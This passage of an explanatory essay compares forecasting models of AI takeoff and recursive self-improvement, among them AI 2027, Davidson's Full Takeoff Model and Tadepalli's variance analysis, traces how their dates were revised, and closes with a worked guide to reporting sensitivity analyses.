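| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 months |

Each calendar time is the human-only time multiplied by (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a), where a and b are the speed-ups at the start and end. The total calendar time is close to the published median of about a year. If the speed-up had stayed at 5, the same 118 years of work would have taken almost 24 years.

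The whole result therefore depends on guesses about research speed under conditions no one has seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the last human-only stage, and of June 2027 to beyond 2100 for superintelligence. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Four larger models

Other forecasters tried to reduce the guesswork by modelling what drives AI progress. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. It then projected when cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms would make that much effective compute affordable, and used that as its date for transformative AI.

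Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept a requirement based on the brain but let AI speed up its own development. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. In Davidson's central estimate, effective compute has to grow a hundredfold to take AI from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach all of them. This automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, works similarly but also lets investment in compute respond to the economic return from automation.

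The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses METR's time horizon as its reference point instead of the brain. Its first stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second stage AI improves at research taste, and in the third it does all the research. The model calculates the pace in every stage from coding labour, research taste and computation for experiments.

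| Model | How it sets the requirement | Growth of effective compute | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Human brain | Projected trends, with no feedback from AI | 2050, transformative AI |
| Full Takeoff Model | Human brain | Research equation with automation | 2040, all cognitive tasks |
| GATE | Human brain | Research equation with automation and investment | 2034, full automation |
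| AI Futures Model | Time horizon | Research equation with separate coding and taste | Late 2030, automated coder (Lifland's settings) |

The last three use the same growth law as the toy models. They add hardware, tasks and money, but whether AI's own research keeps accelerating still depends on how fast the workforce grows relative to how fast new ideas get harder to find.

In the AI Futures Model's median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research would take 20% longer than the last, though doublings would get shorter in 38% of runs. In the older *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If these were doublings of software efficiency, the two medians would correspond to an r of about 0.8 and 2.1, on opposite sides of the threshold. The AI Futures Model can still reach superintelligence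 below the threshold because its supply of computing power keeps growing.

Even with the added components, the model's first stage still depended on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave 2029 for an automated coder. Replacing the accelerating horizon with an exponential one moved the date to 2034. Using an exponential with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought it back to 2030. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo on everything except the shape of this one benchmark trend would therefore differ from him on the date by up to five years.

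By August 2026 the modellers considered this a serious weakness. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and gave most weight to the second. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made coders twice as fast, that the speed multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a multiplier of 20. For the multiplier to rise from 2 to 20, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A threshold of 40 would add only about five months. Plausible time-horizon thresholds, by contrast, range from a month to a century, a difference of about ten doublings.

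### What the revisions reveal

If the larger models had captured how AI progress works, their predicted dates should have changed mainly when new data arrived. Some of the changes did follow new data.

| Change | Old date | New date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, new growth rates | 2040 | Late 2034 | Data on computation and algorithms |
| Full Takeoff Model, new starting point as well | Late 2034 | Late 2028 | A judgement about what AI could already do |
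| *AI 2027* horizon method, corrected | August 2027 | November 2029 | Errors and improvements |
| AI Futures Model in place of the *AI 2027* horizon method | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 | Mostly new equations |
| Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder, early 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | A reassessment after three months |
| Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

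The first two rows come from an early 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, in which two changes to the inputs moved the date by about twelve years while the equations stayed the same. The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold, based on newer measurements. This shortens the time needed to cross the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation from ten years to 3.7, before counting any speedup from AI. The second change rests on an estimate that AI systems from 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the person who made it acknowledged was hard to ground in evidence.

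The AI Futures Model moved dates in the opposite direction, mostly for reasons unrelated to new observations. With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, about five years after the first date and three years after the second. Of the five-year difference, about two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated. One year each came from slower growth in computation and staff, from counting computation for experiments, and from new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted.

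Part of the two-year item was a conceptual mistake. The old model left out the fact that ideas get harder to find, so permanently doubling research effort would have doubled the growth rate of software forever. The mistake went unnoticed even though diminishing returns are a standard part of the toy models.

Forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. This figure averages very different quantities, including benchmark scores and data centre construction. They scored AI's effect on the speed of research, which drives the scenario's takeoff, at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of its starting point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines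 Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The August update brought little further change. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from coding speed, revenue and time horizons, and became slightly more confident. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed. METR's report and the 1.7-fold speed-up came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's August settings had implied less than a 4% chance of that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had been grading as too fast since February.

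They looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions and call their analysis highly preliminary. A result with a 4% chance can occur even if a model is right. But suppose a forecaster gave this model 80% credence and a rival model 20%, and the rival gave such a speed-up a 20% chance. After the observation, the odds would be 0.8 × 0.04 to 0.2 × 0.2, which leaves the original model with 44%. A single surprise of this size should make a fairly confident user doubt the model, but it doesn't identify which part is wrong.

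The surprise would also be smaller if AI had caused less of Anthropic's acceleration. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which counts against this explanation, but its reasons are redacted and can't be checked. If nostalgebraist is right, the model's low probability for an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 could still have been reasonable.

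The *AI 2027* model, which had a programming error and left out diminishing returns, gave a date of 2027 or 2028. The improved model gave a date in the early 2030s, but by November 2026 the forecasters expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027. The cruder model had been closer to their latest view, though for reasons they had already rejected. Agreement on a date is therefore poor evidence that a model's mechanism is correct.

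### Explicit models and unstated guesses

Lifland defends such models partly on the grounds that people have to act on some view of AI's future. A student who pays for law school without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that it won't soon transform legal work. Without modelling, people have only intuition to rely on, and *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares modelling to war games about Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though no one expects a real war to unfold the same way.

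Titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but objects to presenting them as rigorous research and attaching them to a compelling story. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on it. People can give more weight to a number from a simulation than to the same number offered as a guess. One commenter on the critique recalled an economics paper on government debt that supporters of austerity had cited across Europe until other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

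A graph on the *AI 2027* website lends some support to this objection. It showed past time horizons with a smooth curve rising steeply through 2027, and two of the project's contributors later shared versions of it when new results seemed to fit. The forecasters had drawn the curve separately from their timelines model, with each doubling meant to take 15% less time than the last instead of 10%, and a coding error changed its shape further. They apologised, but noted that their actual model predicted slower growth in 2025, so using it would have made the new results look like stronger support for short timelines.

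Critics could find these faults only because the forecasters had published a description of the model and its code. The forecasters also offered money for corrections and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. No reader could have found a nine-month programming error in an unexplained guess of 2027, or shown that the guess was insensitive to its starting point. This is good evidence that explicit models make disagreements easier to locate, but much weaker evidence that they give better dates. Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when his preferred model gave December 2028. He later thought he had been right to adjust the model's date, though his forecasts then moved earlier again.

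Both sides recommend plans that would still make sense if AI developed much faster or slower than expected. For the forecasters, that includes preparing for a scenario like *AI 2027*. Titotal declined to propose another model, saying it would probably be just as shaky, and gave no probability for an early date. A reader persuaded by the critique therefore knows not to rely on 2027, but still has to decide how much to prepare for that possibility.

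## How to report a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs are responsible for the spread in a model's results, while an uncertainty analysis measures how wide that spread is. A forecaster needs both, since an input can account for most of a spread that is too small to matter. Modellers often confuse the two. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis, drawn from 19 fields, and found that 24 of them contained only an uncertainty analysis.

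### Changing one input at a time

A common method is to move one input at a time to the ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. In a takeoff model, this can rank the inputs wrongly. In the feedback law with a first doubling of one month, raising the target from 20 doublings to 40 adds less than a month at r = 1.2 but more than four centuries at r = 0.8, so a modeller whose central value is r = 1.2 would call the target unimportant.

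| Change | Effect on takeoff time, starting from r = 1.2 | Effect starting from r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target raised from 20 to 40 doublings | 1.1 times as long | 33 times as long |
| First doubling lengthened from 1 to 8 months | 8 times as long | 8 times as long |
| r switched to the other value | 20 times as long | One-twentieth as long |

The target has the smallest effect in one column and the largest in the other. Two modellers using the same equations and ranges could publish opposite rankings because they started from different central values.

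The method also understates the range of results. Starting from r = 1.2, the longest takeoff it gives is 164 months. With all three inputs at their slow values, takeoff lasts 43,254 months, or about 3,600 years.

Changing one input at a time is acceptable in the spreadsheet with a fixed doubling time, because takeoff time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Each input therefore has the same proportional effect whatever the value of the other. Saltelli and colleagues also accept the method for linear models, but they could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers they examined, and it was clearly nonlinear in 61%.

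Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If three inputs are the sides of a cube, with their central values in the middle, this method reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners. Every point it reaches lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube, but the equivalent share falls to 8% with six inputs and 0.25% with ten. The argument counts all combinations equally, so it matters less if the corners are very unlikely, but in takeoff models the corners often contain the most extreme results.

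A global analysis, which varies all the inputs together, is better. In the 2019 review, 41% of the papers did this, 34% changed one input at a time, and the rest had an unclear sensitivity analysis or none. Saltelli and colleagues judged that 42% of the papers failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly, though their alternative estimates range from just over 20% to 65%, depending on how the unclear cases are treated.

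In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, Saltelli and a different group of co-authors urged modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. They also warned that adding detail to a model adds uncertain inputs, so a larger model can give a less certain answer.

### Sampling and variance shares

The usual global method is Monte Carlo sampling, which Davidson and Houlden used. Each run draws every input from a probability distribution. With enough runs, the random sampling error is small. For example, if about half of 10,000 runs end in an explosion, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point. Adding runs reduces only this sampling error, not the error from badly chosen distributions.

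The modeller can then divide the variance of the results among the inputs. The standard measures are Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average result when X is fixed at one value and the other inputs still vary. If that average changes a lot with X, the index is high. The index equals the share of the variance in Y that learning X would remove, on average.

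Some of the variance comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The total index includes these:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y | every input except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the value of every input except X. An input with a high first-order index is a good candidate for further measurement. The modeller can fix an input whose total index is near zero with little effect on the output. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify fixing an input, because the input may still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

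A modeller can estimate the first-order index by running the model in pairs. Both runs in a pair use the same value of X but draw every other input separately, and the correlation between their results is the index. For the total index, the two runs share every input except X, and the index is 1 minus the correlation. Both procedures assume that the inputs are independent.

### A full decomposition on eight rows

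Three inputs with two values each give eight combinations, so random sampling is unnecessary. The rows below use the feedback law. Takeoff times differ by a factor of several thousand, so the last column gives their base-10 logarithms.

| First doubling (months) | r | Doublings | Takeoff time (months) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 20 | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 40 | 9.1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 164 | 2.21 |
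| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 5,407 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 20 | 66 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 40 | 73 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20 | 1,311 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 40 | 43,254 | 4.64 |

If all eight rows are equally likely, the variance due to one input is the square of half the difference between the average logarithms at its two values. The four rows with r at 0.8 have an average logarithm of 3.425, and the four with r at 1.2 average 1.389. Half the difference is 1.018, and its square is 1.037.

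| Source of variance | First average | Second average | Half the difference | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (0.8 or 1.2) | 3.425 | 1.389 | 1.018 | 1.037 | 68% |
| First doubling (1 or 8 months) | 1.956 | 2.859 | 0.452 | 0.204 | 13% |
| Target (20 or 40 doublings) | 2.017 | 2.797 | 0.390 | 0.152 | 10% |
| Interaction of r and target | | | 0.369 | 0.136 | 9% |
| Total | | | | 1.529 | 100% |

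To measure the interaction between r and the target, the modeller compares the effect of the target at each value of r. Raising the target adds 1.519 to the logarithm when r is 0.8 and 0.041 when r is 1.2. The size of the interaction is a quarter of the difference between those two effects, or 0.369. The first doubling has no interactions here because it multiplies every takeoff time by the same factor, which adds a constant to the logarithm.

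The first three shares are the first-order indices. Adding the interaction to the shares for both r and the target gives total indices of 77% for r and 19% for the target, while the first doubling stays at 13%. The total indices sum to more than 100% because they count the interaction twice. The first doubling has a higher first-order index than the target but a lower total index, so which of the two matters more depends on whether r is already known.

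The 68% for r is also an average of two cases. Learning that r is 1.2 would remove 87% of the variance, because the target then hardly affects the result, but learning that it is 0.8 would remove only 49%.

### How the shares depend on the ranges

Variance shares depend on both the model and the ranges chosen for its inputs. The next table uses the same equations and changes only the ranges.

| Values allowed | r | First doubling | Target | Interaction |
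|---|---|---|---|---|
| r of 0.8 or 1.2 | 68% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| r of 0.9 or 1.1 | 43% | 42% | 10% | 5% |
| r of 1.2 or 1.6 | 10% | 90% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Any value between the original ends, for all three inputs | 77% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

Halving the range for r makes the length of the first doubling as important as r. If the range keeps its original width but lies entirely above 1, r accounts for only a tenth of the variance. So r matters most when the modeller is unsure whether progress will accelerate, but the length of the first doubling matters most when the modeller is already sure that it will.

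In the last row, each input is spread evenly across its range, on a logarithmic scale for the first doubling. The target's share falls to about 4% because its effect is largest when r is close to 0.8, and fewer runs now have r near that value.

The variance shares also depend on the scale of the result. If the modeller decomposes the variance of takeoff time in months instead of its logarithm, the 43,254-month row dominates, and the shares are 20% for r, 18% for the target and 12% for the first doubling, with interactions accounting for the remaining half. Logarithms suit questions about how many times longer takeoff might last. A yes-or-no result is better than either scale for questions about whether something will happen by a given date.

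### The Full Takeoff Model

Running a model with every input at its central value doesn't necessarily give the median result. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, takeoff is the time from when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. His summary, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, reports a takeoff of about five years from a single run with best-guess inputs, but a median of about three years from a Monte Carlo analysis.

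Part of the difference comes from how Davidson filtered the draws. Some combinations implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, so he redrew them. This lowered the median gap in effective compute between the two milestones from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The simulation also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff.

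Davidson ran the model 10,000 times. Each input was equally likely to fall between its conservative value and his best guess or between his best guess and its aggressive value, so none could fall outside the range he had chosen. He also correlated related inputs. For instance, if investment grows quickly in one part of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. Davidson thinks he set these correlations too high, which would make extreme results too common.

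The table gives takeoff times in years. In the second set of runs, the median computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 100,000 times lower. The last column gives the modeler's own view after allowing for what the model omits.

| Percentile | Main simulation | Lower training requirements | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
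| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's median is almost the same as the simulation's, but his range is much wider. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in using new systems and for work such as gathering data. A reader who saw only the medians would think these adjustments hardly mattered.

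To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The most important were, in order:

1. the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap in effective compute between the two milestones
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
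6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace extra training

Saltelli and colleagues found the same pairing of a global uncertainty analysis with a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis in medicine and economics. This pairing shows the spread of results reasonably well but explains its causes poorly. In Davidson's model, the first two inputs constrain each other, so you learn little about the pair by changing either one alone. For example, if AI that can do everything needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest existing training run, the gap between the milestones can't exceed a thousandfold.

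The second simulation partly makes up for this, because it shifts one important distribution and lets everything else vary. Lower training requirements shorten the median takeoff by 40% and halve the 90th percentile. They also bring the median date for full automation forward from 2043 to 2034. Training requirements therefore matter a great deal even when the other inputs are uncertain. Readers can't tell from the published summary whether the inputs lower on the list are in the right order.

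### Tadepalli's two conditions

In October 2026, Tadepalli carried out a full variance analysis of whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) to improve fast enough. Improvements in efficiency alone run into the ceiling described earlier. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

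Each condition compares an observed growth rate with the growth of research staff:

efficiency returns = g ÷ n

capability returns = (k × s × h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × n)

Both must exceed 1. The growth rates of efficiency, research staff and METR's time horizon are g, n and h respectively. The fraction of the horizon's growth that comes from software is s, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. The number k describes how quickly long tasks become rare.

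Tadepalli converts time horizons to capability by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that people still do. The human share therefore keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
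| Efficiency growth, g | 0.92 a year | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff, n | 0.86 a year | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Task-length number, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's part of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth, h | 1.93 a year | 1.57–2.36 | Under 1% |

At the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are about 3.5, so an explosion only just occurs. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. In another 37%, only slow efficiency growth prevented an explosion.

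He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, which comes from a period when people did most of the research and computation was growing.

Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so the total index for efficiency growth is 45% plus 31%, or 76%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

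An input can account for a small share of the variance and still be poorly measured. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 of METR's tasks, only 15 of which took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would have lowered k from 1.31 to 0.52. Uncertainty in k accounts for only 2% of the variance because capability returns are usually far above 1. If efficiency growth were fast, the capability condition would become the more likely obstacle, and k would matter more.

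The range for efficiency growth is questionable. Tadepalli set its width by averaging the uncertainties his four sources reported, which leaves out the disagreement between them. The lowest of the four estimates is 0.09 a year, far below the bottom of his range.

A modeller could instead pick one of the four sources at random in each draw, using Tadepalli's weights, and then draw a value from that source's range. The efficiency condition would hold in about 57% of draws, almost the same as before. But in one draw in six, efficiency would grow far too slowly for an explosion whatever the other inputs were, so the 45% share would probably rise. His conclusion that efficiency growth most needs better measurement would still hold.

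### A reporting list

These nine items would let a reader check a takeoff model's results and see what drives them.

1. Define the outcome exactly. In the eight rows above, r alone determines whether takeoff finishes within ten years: every row with r at 1.2 does, and no row with r at 0.8 does. If the question is whether it finishes within two years, r and the first doubling matter equally. In Davidson's simulation, the median takeoff is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. A smaller gap between his milestones makes takeoff faster but, with training requirements fixed, delays full automation. An input can therefore be optimistic for one outcome and pessimistic for another.

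2. Give the source of each range, and say whether it is a measurement, an extrapolation or a guess. Davidson's range for the gap in effective compute runs from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold. He drew on comparisons between language models, which suggested about 100,000-fold, and on brain sizes, which suggested about a hundredfold. The dispute over Forethought's effective limits shows how much can depend on the top of a guessed range. Stating the sources also makes it harder to adjust ranges until the answer looks acceptable. Saltelli and colleagues point out that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide result, which tempts modellers to do just that.

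3. Report the correlations between inputs, including any that are assumed to be zero. Suppose that in the eight-row example a slow first doubling always came with the low value of r. The variance of the logarithm would be 60% higher than if the two were independent. If a slow first doubling always came with the high value of r, it would be 60% lower. The range of each input would be the same in all three cases. When inputs are correlated, the ordinary variance shares no longer add up neatly, so the modeller should also show the effect of varying the correlated inputs as a group.

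4. Give the probability of each growth regime. The median of the eight rows is about 118 months, but no row falls between 73 and 164 months, because r is above 1 on one side of that gap and below 1 on the other. It's more useful to say that half the rows accelerate and take 8 to 73 months, while the other half slow down and take at least 164. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 work, Davidson shows how he reached such a probability. He began with a 50% chance of a software-only singularity from efficiency gains, raised it to 85% to include capability gains, then lowered it to 70% for limits on experiments and to 65% for algorithms that depend on larger hardware. A reader who disagrees with one step can change it and keep the rest.

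5. Use quantiles instead of means. The mean of the eight takeoff times is about 6,300 months, or 524 years, and seven of the eight rows are shorter than that. Some runs may also never reach the target, in which case the mean is infinite but the median may still be finite. The modeller should include those runs when calculating the quantiles, or state how many are missing. Davidson's takeoff times cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100, and at least a tenth of his runs don't.

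6. State the break-even values, at which the conclusion changes. In Tadepalli's model, with staff growth at its central value, efficiency has to double at least every 9.7 months for an explosion to be possible. His central estimate is a doubling every 9.0 months. A reader can see at once that an error of three weeks in the doubling time would reverse the result, which is hard to tell from the 49% figure. Break-even values also don't depend on the probability distributions, so people who disagree about those can still use them.

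7. Report both first-order and total variance shares, with the scale of the result. First-order shares help a funder or a company decide what to measure next. Total shares show which inputs a simpler model could safely fix. A ranking from changes to one input at a time can stand beside them, but the modeller should repeat it from several starting points, as the first table shows.

8. Try alternative structures. The eight rows assume that research needs only labour. Suppose the modeller adds eight more in which labour and fixed computation combine by the Cobb–Douglas rule, with a labour weight of 0.55. The choice of rule then accounts for 38% of the variance in the logarithm of takeoff time, compared with 32% for r, 15% for the target and 4% for the first doubling. (Interactions make up the rest.) Some of the new rows take hundreds of millions of years, so these shares shouldn't be read too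 precisely, but the input that looked dominant has dropped to second place. Similarly, the shape of the *AI 2027* curve mattered more for some dates than AI's current abilities did. If the modeller has no basis for giving each structure a probability, separate results for each are better than a pooled distribution.

9. List what was held fixed. An input that never varies has a variance share of zero, however important it is in reality. Tadepalli's model has no limit on computation for experiments, so his analysis can't show whether that limit matters more than efficiency growth. It also holds the number of human researchers constant. Davidson's model leaves out training data and assumes that developers put new systems to work without delay. He lists these omissions with the direction in which each would move the result, and allows for them in his own estimates. Even a perfect variance analysis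 measures the importance of a parameter in the equations, which may differ greatly from its importance in the world.
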